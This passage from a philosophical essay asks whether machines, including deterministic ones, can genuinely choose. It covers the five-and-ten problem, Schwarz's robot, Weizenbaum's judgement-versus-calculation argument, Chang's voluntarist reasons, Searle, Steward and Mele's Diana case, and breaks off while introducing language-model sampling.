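A system that can truthfully answer yes to the first three questions and no to the last is likely to believe it is free. A thermostat fails because it cannot model itself. Lloyd thinks a phone's operating system might pass, because it already has to allocate memory and processing time to itself, and programmers could enable it to answer questions about how it works. He does not think that passing requires consciousness. He admits that someone could wire a simple automaton to answer "yes, yes, yes, no", but those answers would not be truthful.

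Proving that nobody could predict a decider quickly would not show that the decider was free. Krumm and Müller (2021), in *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism*, explain why with the example of John Smith, a cook who could make thousands of breakfasts. Scientists scan John and his apartment in the evening, lock a computer in a safe and leave it to simulate his night. One morning he remembers his late wife, who was Canadian, and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup, which is also what the computer predicts. John might doubt that he had chosen freely if the computer finished half an hour before breakfast. He would have the same reason for doubt if it finished an hour after breakfast, inside a safe that nobody could open, so the speed of the prediction can't matter.

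Krumm and Müller think it matters more whether the simulation had to contain something corresponding to John's thoughts about his wife. If it did, he could regard those thoughts as the source of the decision. They conjecture that reproducing the outputs of most processes requires something close to a step-by-step copy, but they could not settle it.

A deliberator also doesn't need Lloyd's theorem to be uncertain about its choice. A system that already had the result of its calculation would have no reason to calculate.

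### A program that knows too much about itself

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give an example in which a machine chooses badly because it knows enough about itself to predict its own choice. The paper is about agents that are part of the world they reason about. A chess program avoids this problem because its model contains the board and the opponent's replies but not the program itself.

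In the five-and-ten problem, an agent can take $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. Let `A()` be the amount it takes and `U()` the amount it ends up with. The agent and its world are two short programs, and each can refer to the other's code:

`A() = 5 if it finds a proof that "if A() = 5 then U() = x, and if A() = 10 then U() = y", with x > y; otherwise 10`

`U() = A()`

The numbers *x* and *y* can each be 0, 5 or 10. The agent searches for a proof and takes the $10 if it finds none. If it searches for long enough, it always finds one and takes the $5, even though the $10 is worth more.

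To see why, let P be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0".

1. Suppose that P is provable. Then the agent eventually finds the proof, sees that 5 is more than 0 and takes the $5.
2. The first half of P is then true, since the agent takes the $5 and gets $5.
3. The second half is true too, because logicians count "if *p* then *q*" as true whenever *p* is false, and the agent does not take the $10.
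4. So if P is provable, P is true. Given enough time, the agent can prove this.
5. According to Löb's theorem, anyone who can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P. So the agent finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

The second half of P is true only in the logician's sense. As a counterfactual it is false, because the agent would have received $10 if it had taken the $10. The agent needs the counterfactual but relies on the logician's conditional, which is true because the agent chooses the $5. More thinking therefore won't correct the mistake.

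An agent that reasons with probabilities instead of proofs has a different problem. If it is certain it will not take the $10, it gives that act a probability of 0, so calculating the probability of any result given the act would require dividing 0 by 0.

A little uncertainty about its own choice does not reliably help an agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine one that is confident it will take the left path and thinks it would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It therefore expects that going right would mean it was insane, with many bad consequences. If it always goes left for that reason, something has gone wrong.

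Another suggestion is that the agent should occasionally act at random, at moments it cannot foresee, to learn what its other options lead to. But the result of a rare random act can mislead. A security guard might get away with one unpredictable theft, even though an employer who is a good judge of character would never hire a guard disposed to steal.

People who know they will take the $10 may also think they would take the $5 only under strange conditions, such as being blind, but they still take the $10. Demski and Garrabrant conclude that human decision-making involves something nobody yet understands.

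Their example supports a weaker claim than Levi's. An agent can harmlessly have a prediction of its own choice, as Lloyd could have had at lunch, but problems arise when it uses that prediction to work out what its other options would lead to. A good design would therefore keep such predictions out of the agent's comparison of options.

### Schwarz's robot

Schwarz describes such a design, though he arrives at it by asking what a person's options really are. Suppose a doctor thinks she should give her patient drug A, but someone has put another drug in the packaging without her knowledge, so she cannot give drug A. She could instead regard her option as giving the patient whatever is in the packet, but even that would be impossible if she were about to have a seizure that prevented her from opening it. Each time, she has to describe her option in a way that assumes less, until all that remains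 is something like *trying* to open the packet. Van Inwagen's click similarly reduces the option of leaving the room to that of trying the door.

Schwarz then considers how to build a robot with a database of goals and information and a central processor wired to its wheels and limbs. The obvious approach is to find out which movement each signal causes, and to send the signal for raising the left arm whenever the robot would benefit from raising it. This fails when a wall blocks the arm, because the robot may not know the wall is there, and pressing against it could be useful or disastrous.

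Schwarz gives the robot a set of basic options, such as X1, X2 and X3, which he calls motor commands. Choosing a command normally sends a particular signal down a particular wire. The database contains beliefs about each command's likely effects. For example, X2 normally raises the left arm, but presses it against anything in the way. X2 is a primitive symbol and does not mean "I raise my left arm" or "I send a current down this wire". In the database, no fact about the world logically implies that the robot will choose X2 or that it won't.

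Suppose that raising the arm freely is worth 10 to the robot, pressing it against a wall is worth −2, and moving back a few steps is worth 3. If the robot thinks there is a 30% chance of a wall, trying to raise the arm (X2) is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−2) = 6.4, so it chooses X2. Moving back is better if the chance of a wall is above 7/12, or about 58%. The robot can make this comparison without knowing whether it can raise its arm.

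The designer does not need to program in all these beliefs. The robot can try commands at random early in its life and learn from the results what it can do in the ordinary sense, such as raise its arm or lift a weight.

The robot takes for granted that all its commands are available, so it never has to learn which ones are. Schwarz thinks a designer would have little reason to let it doubt this. If it suspected that something might prevent it from choosing X2, it would have to consider *trying* to choose X2, and then whether something might prevent it from trying. Doubts about walls and weak batteries affect only what it expects to happen after it chooses a command.

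The designer would also leave out any account of what causes the robot to choose a command. Otherwise the robot might choose a command in order to bring about the past causes of that choice, which it cannot influence, like someone who hires a limousine in order to be rich. For the same reason, Schwarz would not let the robot think that different choices come with different laws of nature, which is part of what makes the case of Jocasta so awkward. Leaving out these causes also saves computation.

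The design also seems to avoid the five-and-ten problem. Even a robot that knew a great deal about its own circuits could consider X2 without contradicting anything in its database, so it would have no false "if" clause from which every conclusion would follow. This works only if nobody adds a strict rule linking X2 to the current in a wire. With such a rule, a robot that could predict the current could also predict its choice, and the problem might return.

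A robot built this way would see its options as having effects but no causes, and it would be certain that all of them were available. Because its database contains nothing about where its choices come from, it would not regard them as random, and they would seem to enter the physical world from outside. Yet the robot could be deterministic, and an engineer could trace each choice to the contents of the database and the currents in the wires.

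### Does this explain freedom away?

If a designer would have good reason to give a deterministic robot this outlook, a person with a similar outlook cannot use it as evidence that her choices are not mechanical. Schwarz suspects that people evolved to work in roughly this way, but his evidence is thin. The reply to the critic does not require this claim, because the robot is already a counterexample to the critic's assumption that a mechanism would see its choices differently.

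Van Inwagen thinks that people could hardly survive without deliberating, and that they could not deliberate without believing that they sometimes have more than one option. They would therefore have evolved to hold that belief whether or not it was true, so he concedes that their holding it is no evidence for it. He keeps the belief anyway, because he finds that he cannot give it up and does not find it plausible that it is an illusion.

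But a belief that loses its value as evidence may still be true. *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom* points out that accounts based on what deliberators don't know can explain why people seem free if they are not, or serve as compatibilist accounts of their freedom if they are.

Decision theorists disagree in a similar way. List (2024), in *Decision theory presupposes free will*, quotes the economist Itzhak Gilboa, who calls free will an illusion but essential to rational decision-making. List replies that if only one option were possible, advice about what to choose would be pointless or might recommend something impossible. The robot example suggests that advice can be useful even if only one command will ever be sent, provided that the robot would choose whichever command it judged best. The robot's representation of the future has to branch into different options, as that of McCarthy's deterministic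 actor does, but the physical future does not have to branch.

Whether the robot's outlook is an illusion depends on what it includes. The robot correctly represents that it has not yet decided and that it would normally send whichever signal it judged best. Its database contains no causes of its choices, but it also doesn't contain the claim that nothing causes them, just as a road map without contour lines does not represent the land as flat. If the human sense of freedom is like this, the robot example explains it without showing that it is mistaken.

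Schwarz thinks people go further and are implicitly committed to a picture in which choices really do come from outside the natural order. He has no hope that this picture is true, though he thinks it may be too useful to give up. If he is right about what people believe, part of their sense of freedom is an illusion in any world where choices have causes. It is hard to tell by introspection whether he is right, because being unaware of any cause feels very much like being aware that there is none.

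A critic can still object that a database with no entries about causes is not a *feeling* of freedom. The robot would treat its options as open, and a programmer could enable it to report this, but Schwarz's design does not settle whether it feels anything. This objection concerns consciousness, not determinism, so it would apply equally to a robot that chose its commands by chance.

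## What critics say calculation leaves out

A critic can accept that a machine lists its options, works out what each would lead to, treats none as settled in advance and acts on the comparison. The critic may still say that this is only calculation and a person who chooses does something more. Consciousness is the most familiar suggestion. Others are judgement, the power to create a reason when existing reasons run out, a gap between having reasons and acting on them, and having goals of one's own.

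A capacity that critics say calculation leaves out supports their objection only if choosing requires it, people have it, and machines lack it. If a chess program lacks the capacity but an engineer could add it, the critics have found a flaw in that program rather than a limit on machines in general.

### Judgement and calculation

Joseph Weizenbaum wrote the conversation program ELIZA at MIT in the 1960s. One version, DOCTOR, replied to a patient's remarks with questions, much as a psychiatrist might. According to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025), some of his colleagues asked for privacy so they could tell the program their secrets, and psychiatrists suggested using such programs with real patients. This alarmed him, and in 1976 he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, subtitled *From Judgment to Calculation*.

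SSRC's Just Tech summarizes the book's main distinction as one between deciding and choosing. Deciding is a computational activity that somebody could program. Choosing comes from judgement, which can take account of non-mathematical factors such as emotions.

One of Weizenbaum's reasons for the contrast is weak. *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes a passage where Weizenbaum says that "judgment" is the wrong word for what computers do, because a logical process "could have only one outcome". That is close to the argument from determination. It also fails to distinguish calculation from judgement, since a magistrate who hears overwhelming evidence may be bound to convict, but she is still judging the case.

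His better argument is about knowledge:

1. Choosing requires judgement.
2. Judgement in human affairs draws on things people know only because they have human bodies, or because other people have treated them as human beings.
3. A computer's experience of the world must differ from a person's, so it cannot know these things as people do.
4. So a computer can decide, but it cannot choose.

His example is touching someone in sympathy. The knowledge behind this is partly bodily, and acquiring it requires at least having a hand. He thought any description of that knowledge in symbols would lose something that matters for some human purposes.

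John McCarthy, who reviewed the book, disagreed about step 3. In his *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate* (1976), he pointed out that people who can neither see nor hear may develop views of the world surprisingly similar to everyone else's, so very different experience can lead to much the same understanding. But these people have human bodies and were raised by other people, so the example doesn't quite cover the knowledge Weizenbaum had in mind.

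More seriously, the argument supports a narrower conclusion than step 4. An intelligent creature from another planet that had no hands and had never met a human being would probably make a bad psychotherapist for people, but it could still choose a mate or a place to live. Weizenbaum himself wrote that a computer's intelligence must be alien to human intelligence only "with respect to a certain range of human affairs". If he was right, a computer may lack the knowledge to choose well within that range, but this does not show that it makes no choices.

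James Moor made a similar reply in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979), where he says that Weizenbaum confuses a lack of information with a lack of competence. A physician from elsewhere may make better medical decisions for a community than any of its members, and a computer that never gets a bacterial infection might be very good at deciding how to treat one.

Moor drew his evidence from existing programs. Arthur Samuel's checkers program looked a few moves ahead and scored the resulting positions by adding up weighted features of the board. It adjusted the weights as it played, sometimes against itself, and eventually beat a champion. DENDRAL was expert at working out the structure of certain families of molecules from laboratory data. MYCIN used more than 200 rules to recommend drugs for bacterial infections, and could explain how it reached a conclusion or why it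 requested a piece of information. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

Moor thought such explanations matter most where it is hard to say which decisions are correct, as with a professor's grades. A computer might conceivably give outstanding reasons for a legal ruling, so he treated its competence as a question for testing. This is a good reply to anyone who says computers could never judge well. But MYCIN used criteria that came from experts, and Weizenbaum could say the experts had done the judging when they decided which facts about a patient should count.

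On that reading, judging means working out what matters in a case before any calculation begins. Weizenbaum did not develop the idea very far. In *Wisdom and Machines*, a largely admiring review, Angus (1979) complains that a reader finishes the book wondering what judgement is supposed to be. Angus gives a useful example. Schoolteachers say that you can't add apples and oranges, but you can if you count them as pieces of fruit, and no rule of arithmetic specifies whether to count them that way.

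This is clearer than an appeal to emotion, but it makes judgement seem closer to what machines can do. A programmer could give a program several ways to describe a problem and have it compare how well each one works. A critic may reply that the programmer still had to supply the descriptions. But people also inherit most of their ways of describing things. They sometimes invent new ones, and the critic would need a separate argument to show that no program could.

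The contrast between judgement and calculation also applies among people. *The Limits of Computation* (Berry, 2023) traces it partly to the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, whom Weizenbaum quoted on policymakers who "did not judge; they calculated". If calculating instead of judging were enough to show that a system cannot choose, those policymakers would not have chosen their policies, and Arendt could hardly have blamed them.

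### What computers can do and what they should do

Weizenbaum's main claim was about what computers ought to do. McCarthy's review attributed two views to him: that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as people, and that there are tasks they should not be programmed to do. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) accepted the second but denied the first. He had written that he saw no way to put a bound on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain, and that it would be wrong to argue from present ignorance alone that computers can't do something.

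Weizenbaum feared that psychotherapy by computer would lead patients to see themselves as mere objects. McCarthy could not see what objection remained if the treatment cured people. Weizenbaum compared it to a lobotomy, which also "cures" certain disorders while harming the patient. McCarthy preferred to say that an operation that destroys essential parts of someone's personality does not cure them.

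In the book, Weizenbaum granted that computers can make judicial decisions and might sometimes reach correct ones. He objected that they would always decide on bases that no human being should accept. He thought the limits on using computers can be stated only in terms of what ought to happen.

This view does not depend on whether machines can choose. Someone might believe that a machine can choose and still want a human judge at every trial, because a defendant deserves a hearing from another person. Someone who is sure that a lottery machine chooses nothing may be glad to let it select a jury. Moor also concluded that computers should never decide people's basic goals and values. His reason was that people want computers to serve human ends, and he did not claim that computers would be unable to make such decisions.

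At one point Weizenbaum does base an "ought" on what computers can't do. He wrote that because nobody *now* has any way of making computers wise, nobody ought now to give them tasks that demand wisdom, but this is a claim about the machines of his time. His claim about bodies and upbringing applies to any computer, however advanced, that lacks a human body and a human childhood. However, that claim is about what computers can know about people, and a system can choose without that knowledge.

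### Creating a reason

Swanepoel and Corks (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, identify a more specific capacity, the ability to break a tie by making something into a reason. They take the idea from the philosopher Ruth Chang, who asks readers to imagine someone choosing between careers as a trapeze artist and a philosopher. This person has weighed every consideration, and her reasons favour neither career. She could toss a coin, which seems careless with so much at stake, or go through her reasons again. Chang thinks she could also commit herself to some consideration, such as a secret love of sequins, and thereby *make* it a reason to join the circus. Chang calls such a reason "voluntarist" and the reasons a person already had "given".

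The argument about machines then runs:

1. Occasionally an agent's given reasons run out without settling what to do.
2. The agent can then create a voluntarist reason and act on it, and this ability is a hallmark of agency.
3. AI systems break ties only by other methods.
4. So AI systems lack a hallmark of agency.

The paper supports step 3 by looking at classifiers, which are programs that sort things into categories. Several neural networks may vote on what a photograph shows and tie between "dog" and "cat". The system might then pick the animal that was more common in its training images, compare the networks' confidence scores, or look for the most similar image it has stored. If these methods fail, it can follow the network with the lowest index number, which gives the same answer every time, or draw a number at random.

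None of these methods creates a reason, but it is hard to see why a classifier should create one. The photograph already shows a dog or a cat. A person who couldn't tell which and made her love of dogs a reason to answer "dog" would be making a mistake. Creating a reason could only help someone deciding what to *do*.

Swanepoel and Corks give the example of a manager choosing between two candidates who are both a perfect fit for a job. She wills one candidate's membership of a debating club to be her reason for choosing him, and they say that she is exercising her agency to the fullest extent. But the other candidate might complain that debating counted only because the manager couldn't decide. A coin toss would have treated the two alike, so willing a reason, which Swanepoel and Corks say machines cannot do, may not be the best method in this case.

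Their ties also differ from Chang's hard choices. In *Hard Choices* (2017), Chang holds that the alternatives in such a choice are "on a par", which means that they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good. If two careers were exactly equal, a tiny pay rise in one would make it the better career, but if they are on a par, the choice may remain as hard as before.

A program that gives each option a single score can represent ties but not parity. A more elaborate program could come closer. For example, it could rate the two careers out of 10 for excitement and for security, and its designer could let excitement count for anywhere from 40% to 60% of the total.

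| Career | Excitement | Security | Total if excitement counts for 40% | Total if excitement counts for 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trapeze artist | 9 | 3 | 5.4 | 6.6 |
| Philosopher | 4 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.6 |

Each career comes out ahead on some of the permitted weights. If philosophers get a small pay rise that lifts their security to 8.1, their totals become 6.46 and 5.64, and the program still has no overall winner. (Chang would probably not accept this as an account of parity, but it behaves similarly.)

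Suppose the program now adopts the 60% weight, chooses the trapeze, and keeps that weight for all its later decisions. It has revised its own ranking. Unlike a coin toss, the revision affects its later choices, because the program will tend to prefer exciting options to safe ones. This resembles, at least from the outside, what Chang describes, in which a woman who commits herself to sequins becomes, to some extent, a different sort of person.

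A critic could use another of Chang's distinctions to resist the comparison. In *Commitment, Reasons, and the Will*, Chang (2013) contrasts promises with the commitments people make in love. A promise gives someone a reason because of an existing norm that people have reason to do what they promise. A commitment to a lover needs no such norm, because the commitment is itself the source of the reason. The critic may say the program is more like the promiser, since it adopts its new weight under a rule a programmer wrote beforehand.

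But the programmer's rule only causes the weight to change, and isn't a norm under which adopted weights count as reasons. There is presumably also a causal explanation for why a woman commits herself to sequins rather than to the quiet of a library, and Chang's contrast is compatible with this.

The critic can instead say that changing a number does not create a reason. A reason really counts in favour of an act, whereas the program merely starts to behave as if excitement counted for more. Much of the argument depends on this point, which is difficult to assess because a sceptic could say the same about the woman. Chang, in *Do We Have Normative Powers?*, concedes that a power to create reasons by willing seems mysterious. Without an account of how a person's willing could create a reason, we have little basis for denying that a program's revision does so too. Swanepoel and Corks also suggest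 that willing a reason requires a sense of self. If that means remembering one's commitments and acting in keeping with them, a program could have a simple version. If it means consciousness, the argument depends on consciousness rather than on ties.

Ties are also rare, as Swanepoel and Corks say themselves, because there are nearly always more reasons for one option than for the other. *What is it to be a Rational Agent?* (Chang, 2021) explores the view that creating reasons is a central activity of rational agents, which would make it more important than its rarity suggests. Even so, a woman who accepts one job over another because it is plainly better has chosen it without having to create any reasons. The ability to create reasons may separate people from classifiers and other machines that cannot revise their own rankings, but it doesn't separate them from every machine, and choosing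 doesn't generally seem to require it.

### Searle's gap

The philosopher John Searle argued that reasons are not sufficient for a free act, even when they clearly favour one option. In *Rationality in Action* (2001), he wrote that people normally experience their reasons as leaving the choice to them. He called this "the gap" and identified three forms of it: between the reasons and the decision, between the decision and the start of the action, and between starting a long task and carrying it through. Someone who has decided to learn a language, for example, still has to start studying and then keep studying. An addict with a strong craving may not experience this gap.

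Searle also pointed out that a person with several reasons can act on just one of them. A voter may like a candidate's economic policy and also have gone to the same university as him, but vote for him only because of the policy. On Searle's view, she selects the reason she acts on, rather than simply being moved by the combined force of all her reasons.

It is easy to make a machine whose reasons are insufficient for what it does next, even though a computer seems to have no gap because its stored program, state and input are sufficient. Suppose a chess program scores one move 5 and another 4, then uses a physical source of chance to play the higher-scoring move three times in four and the other move the rest of the time. The scores do not determine which move it makes, but they still help to explain the move. If it plays the higher-scoring one, it does so partly because of the score.

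Few people would think that this program chooses while the ordinary chess program doesn't. The random source has only made it play worse. Searle would have agreed, because he thought free action also needs a conscious self that acts on its reasons. But then the gap alone does not distinguish a chooser from a machine with a source of chance, and the distinction also depends on the conscious self.

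Searle allowed that the brain might be deterministic and the experience of the gap an illusion. He found this hard to believe, because it seemed to him that evolution would then have produced an elaborate process of conscious deliberation that used many resources but made no difference to what people do. That does not follow. Deliberation can be worth the resources it uses even if earlier events determine its outcome, as it was for the program that compared costs before paying the gang.

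### Settling what was unsettled

Helen Steward makes a bolder claim, because she thinks that all action requires an open future, including the actions of many animals. Her argument in *A Metaphysics for Freedom* (2012) is roughly this:

1. When an agent acts, she settles something at that moment, such as whether her arm goes up.
2. Nobody can settle what earlier events have already settled.
3. If determinism is true, earlier events have already settled everything.
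4. So if determinism is true, nothing is an agent.

Steward is confident that there are agents and concludes that determinism is false. Her examples are often ordinary, since even a dog that crosses the room seems to settle where its body goes. She holds that an agent who acts also has the power to refrain.

A compatibilist can object to step 2 that a chess program's search does settle its move, in the sense that different scores would have produced a different move. Steward would answer that the state of the world long before the game had already settled the move. This is the same dispute as the one about van Inwagen's judge. So against a determined machine, her argument is a version of the argument from determination and does not identify a separate capacity that the machine lacks.

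An open future raises the question of what an agent adds. Van Inwagen believes in free will, but in "Free Will Remains a Mystery" (2000) he raised this question as a problem for his own view. He imagines that a woman called Alice is about to either lie or tell the truth, and that God returns the universe to exactly the same state a thousand times and lets it run on. If Alice tells the truth in about half of the replays, it seems to be a matter of chance what she will do in the next one, because everything about her, including her reasons and her character, is the same each time.

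Searle could reply that Alice acts on her reasons whether she tells the truth or lies, and that an explanation of an act need not show it was inevitable. That seems correct. But her reasons for telling the truth explain only why she told it, not why she told it on this replay and lied on the last. The chess program with the random source also has a reason for either move.

Steward answers that the whole animal does the settling, through its control over its parts. An atom decaying by chance inside a dog is not something the dog does. This account adds more to chance than Searle's gap does, because it requires a certain organisation as well as an open future. But a machine can have this general kind of organisation too. When a robot's plan to turn left determines which of its motors run, the state of the whole system controls what the parts do. Steward might insist that animals control their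 parts in a different way, but would then have to explain the difference with more than the word "settle".

If people have an open future, that distinguishes them only from deterministic machines. An engineer can give a machine an open future too by adding a source of physical randomness, but this does not seem to make the machine a chooser.

### Goals of one's own

Another complaint is that a machine pursues somebody else's goals. It resembles Ada Lovelace's remark that the Analytical Engine originates nothing, but it concerns the machine's purposes instead of its results. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell develops a biological account of purposes in *Free Agents* (2023), and a critic can build the following argument on it:

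1. To choose, a system must act for itself, in pursuit of goals that are its own.
2. Living things have goals of their own, because they have to keep themselves alive and some outcomes are good or bad for them.
3. Nothing is good or bad for a computer, and its goals belong to the people who made it or use it.
4. So a computer does not choose.

A bacterium illustrates step 2. *E. coli* swims in a straight line, then tumbles and sets off in a new direction. It tumbles less often while the concentration of sugar is rising, so on the whole it moves towards food. A few lines of code could make a dot on a screen move the same way. But the bacterium will die if it never finds food, whereas nothing happens to the dot.

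In *Naturalizing relevance realization*, Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024) conclude that agency and cognition are fundamentally not computational. According to the editorial *Varieties of agency*, they argue that the agency of organisms emerges to solve the problem of what is relevant in a situation. They hold that algorithms have no such problem to solve and so have no genuine agency.

A chess program is given a board, a list of legal moves and a definition of winning, so it never has to find out that the temperature of the room is irrelevant. A fox crossing a field at night gets no such list and has to pick out the few sounds and smells that matter to it. Angus's example of apples and oranges raises the same issue, because somebody has to decide what to count before anyone can add.

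Some programs do a little of this themselves. Samuel's checkers program learned which features of a position were important by trying different ones from a stockpile. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that Samuel supplied both the stockpile and the goal of the game. But evolution supplied the fox with its senses and its hunger, and the fox cannot attend to radio waves even if they become relevant. On this point, the program and the fox seem to differ in degree.

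The argument is stronger if it relies on the fox having to keep itself alive. But then it contrasts systems that maintain themselves with systems that don't, and calculation is no longer the issue. An engineer might one day build a robot that looks for its own fuel, replaces its worn parts and breaks down for good if it fails. Jaeger and colleagues would presumably deny that any algorithm could keep such a robot going in a world nobody had described to it in advance. If they are right, their argument excludes every machine that only runs an algorithm, which is far more than Weizenbaum or Swanepoel and Corks could claim. It would still not exclude every mechanism, because organisms are mechanisms too.

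The biological account is also an odd one for a critic who wants to defend *human* choice. By its standard, a bacterium acts for itself but a chess program doesn't. Yet the bacterium doesn't seem to compare the options of swimming on and tumbling; it responds to the change in sugar concentration, much as a situation-action machine would. Having goals of one's own may be part of being an agent, but a system can apparently have them without making choices.

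It is unclear whether a system needs goals of its own in order to choose. An accountant who invests a client's savings pursues the client's goals, yet she makes choices. The critic will reply that she took on those goals for reasons of her own, perhaps to earn a living. That is true, but we can then ask where her own goals came from.

### Diana and Ernie

Nobody chose their first goals. A woman may choose medicine because she wants to help people, and she may have cultivated that wish because of something else she valued, but the chain must start with a goal she didn't choose. Babies want food and comfort before they have chosen anything, and later goals develop from such wants under the influence of genes, parents and luck. Moor observed that even adults rarely decide to change their basic goals.

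A critic might reply that a programmer has purposes, whereas genes and luck do not. In *Free Will and Luck* (2006), the philosopher Alfred Mele presents a case that tests this reply. A goddess called Diana lives in a deterministic universe and wants a certain event to take place in thirty years. From the laws of nature and the complete state of the universe, she works out how to assemble a zygote (a fertilised egg) that will grow into a man who brings the event about. She puts the zygote in a woman and never interferes again. The man, Ernie, grows up to be rational and self-controlled. Thirty years later he thinks carefully about what to do, judges that a certain act is best, and does it, just as Diana planned.

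Mele used the case to set out an argument for incompatibilism. Ernie does not act freely, because of the way Diana produced his zygote. There is no important difference between Ernie and any other person who grows from a zygote in a deterministic universe, so nobody in such a universe acts freely. Mele did not endorse the argument, and he takes no side between compatibilism and incompatibilism. Compatibilists usually reject the first premise and say that Ernie does act freely.

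Critics who say that a program cannot choose because a programmer gave it its goals must also say whether Ernie can choose. Diana gave him his goals for a purpose of her own, which he knows nothing about. If he can still choose, then getting goals from a designer does not prevent choosing.

If a bolt of lightning had happened to assemble Ernie's zygote in the same place, the man who grew from it would have had the same thoughts and done the same things for the same reasons. It is hard to believe that this man would have chosen and Ernie did not, when the only difference is a plan somebody made before either of them existed. Susan Wolf's android is different, because its programmer never stops steering it. A critic could deny that either man chooses, but the objection would then rest on determinism rather than on the origin of Ernie's goals.

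A critic who follows Mitchell could instead argue that Ernie's goals are his own because of what he is now. He is alive, so food is good for him and poison is bad for him whatever Diana intended. This is reasonable, but the critic then has to give up the complaint that a machine's goals came from somebody else. The only remaining claim is that machines don't maintain themselves, which is true of chess programs but would not be true of the robot that looks for its own fuel.

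At thirty, Ernie can also ask whether his ambitions are worth having, and give up some that conflict with others he cares about more. A chess program can't question its pursuit of a high score. Ernie's ability to question his goals seems a better reason to call them his own than any fact about where they came from, and it distinguishes people from many machines. The program that adopted a new weight for excitement could revise its goals only within a narrow range that its designer had set. A more capable machine might revise many more of its goals, each in light of the others. Its programmer might have been able to predict those revisions, but that wouldn't distinguish the machine from Ernie, since Diana predicted all of his.

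## Whether human choice undermines the objection

The parity argument applies to people the description that critics use to dismiss machines:

1. People are mechanisms.
2. People choose.
3. So some mechanisms choose.
4. So being a mechanism does not by itself rule out choosing.
5. So anyone who says that a machine cannot choose has to name some other difference between the machine and people.

List supports premise 1 by citing Daniel Dennett, who describes a person as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each a mindless mechanism: "We are each made of mindless robots and nothing else." List infers that if people have free will, an AI system's mechanical make-up does not by itself rule out free will.

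The reply from human choice is a good answer to anyone who objects that nothing inside a computer chooses. Neither the transistors in a chess computer nor the nerve cells in a chess player prefer one move to another.

The argument from human choice can show at most that some mechanisms choose, not that a given machine does. Similarly, the existence of bats disproves the claim that no mammal can fly, but it does not show that whales can.

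Premise 1 implies that people are mechanisms, but not that earlier events determine what they do. If chance plays a part in the brain, people might be mechanisms that choose without being determined. A critic could then still say that a fixed output is never a choice. So the parity argument refutes the complaint that a computer is only a mechanism, but unless human actions are also fixed, it does not refute the complaint that a computer's output is fixed.

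"Choose" must also mean the same thing throughout the argument. In the weak sense of selecting between alternatives, people and chess programs both choose. If "choose" has the stronger sense that critics intend, premise 2 needs support. But most critics of machine agency can't object to that premise, because they complain that the computer analogy leaves out human choice.

A critic can resist the argument by denying that people choose, by denying that people are mechanisms, or by accepting both premises and identifying a further difference between people and machines.

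### Denying that people choose

Hard determinists believe that determinism is true and that it rules out free will, so they conclude nobody has it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, points out that quantum mechanics makes little difference to this reasoning. If the distant past fixes only the probabilities of what people do, one can restate the consequence argument in terms of probabilities and reach the same conclusion.

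A hard determinist can consistently say that no computer chooses. But on this view humans do not choose either, so the computer analogy leaves nothing out. A hard determinist also cannot argue that the programmer is responsible because the programmer, unlike the machine, was free. Whatever follows from the lack of free will also applies to the people assigning blame. In a verse by Ambrose Bierce that Aaronson quotes, a philosopher says that hanging is unjust because there is no free will, and the officers reply that they hang people because they must.

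Hard determinists still need a way to distinguish people who plan what they do from people who don't. List contrasts a premeditated crime with harm that a sleepwalker causes by accident. A hard determinist may refuse to call the planned crime a free choice, but it resulted from comparing options, and the sleepwalker's act did not. In this respect, a machine that compares options resembles the planner.

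In *A Theoretical Computer Science Perspective on Free Will* (Blum and Blum, 2022), the computer scientists Manuel and Lenore Blum reject free will but keep the concept of choice. They define free will as the ability to violate physics, which no animal or machine has. They define the *exercise* of free will as choosing, from two or more options, the one the chooser believes has the greatest utility.

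The Blums' example of a chooser is the Conscious Turing Machine, which has many processors working at the same time. At each tick of its clock, every processor submits a small piece of information to a competition, and the machine broadcasts the winning piece to all the processors. In a chess game, the winning piece might be the question of which move to make, and other processors then compete to suggest moves and point out their consequences. The Blums call these broadcasts conscious thoughts. They say that during the broadcasts the machine knows it has at least two options and will take whichever it judges best. They think this knowledge produces a feeling of free will, whereas Lloyd attributes the feeling to unpredictability.

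None of this requires chance. The Blums' machine normally uses random numbers, but for a deterministic world they replace these with numbers from a formula. They say the machine would not be deciding for itself if an engineer added a processor whose contributions always win, because an outside operator could then override everything else. But a machine that acts under threat of pain or death still decides on the basis of what it knows.

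The Blums' definitions of free will and its exercise do not depend on whether broadcasting a message to every processor amounts to consciousness, which a critic may doubt. Neither definition helps the critic, because people and machines both lack the power to violate physics, and both can select the option they believe is best. To sustain the objection, the critic needs to identify a kind of choice that people have and machines don't.

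### Souls and chance

Dualists hold that a person has a non-physical mind or soul that affects the body. If they are right, premise 1 is false, and people may choose using something that a computer lacks. Nahmias, Allen and Loveall (2019), in *When Do Robots Have Free Will?*, find it mysterious how such a mind could act on a physical body. They add that dualism does not explain why consciousness would let a soul cause things without being caused to do so.

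It is also hard to say how a soul would choose. If it compares options and acts on what it values, it goes through the same steps as a choice machine. If it settles on an option for no reason, it seems to do something closer to tossing a coin. A dualist can answer that souls choose in some further way that nobody can analyse. This answer is difficult to refute, but it explains very little about what the machine lacks.

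A critic can accept premise 1 and appeal to chance, saying that people are undetermined mechanisms and computers are determined ones. But an engineer can give a machine a source of physical chance, so this cannot be a difference between people and machines in general.

### The same seed and the same answer

People in online discussions have recently cited language models, programs that write text one word or part of a word at a time, to argue that machines cannot choose. At each step, a model calculates a probability for every possible next word and uses a random number to pick one. The number usually comes from a pseudorandom generator, a formula that turns a starting number (the seed) into a long series of numbers that look random.

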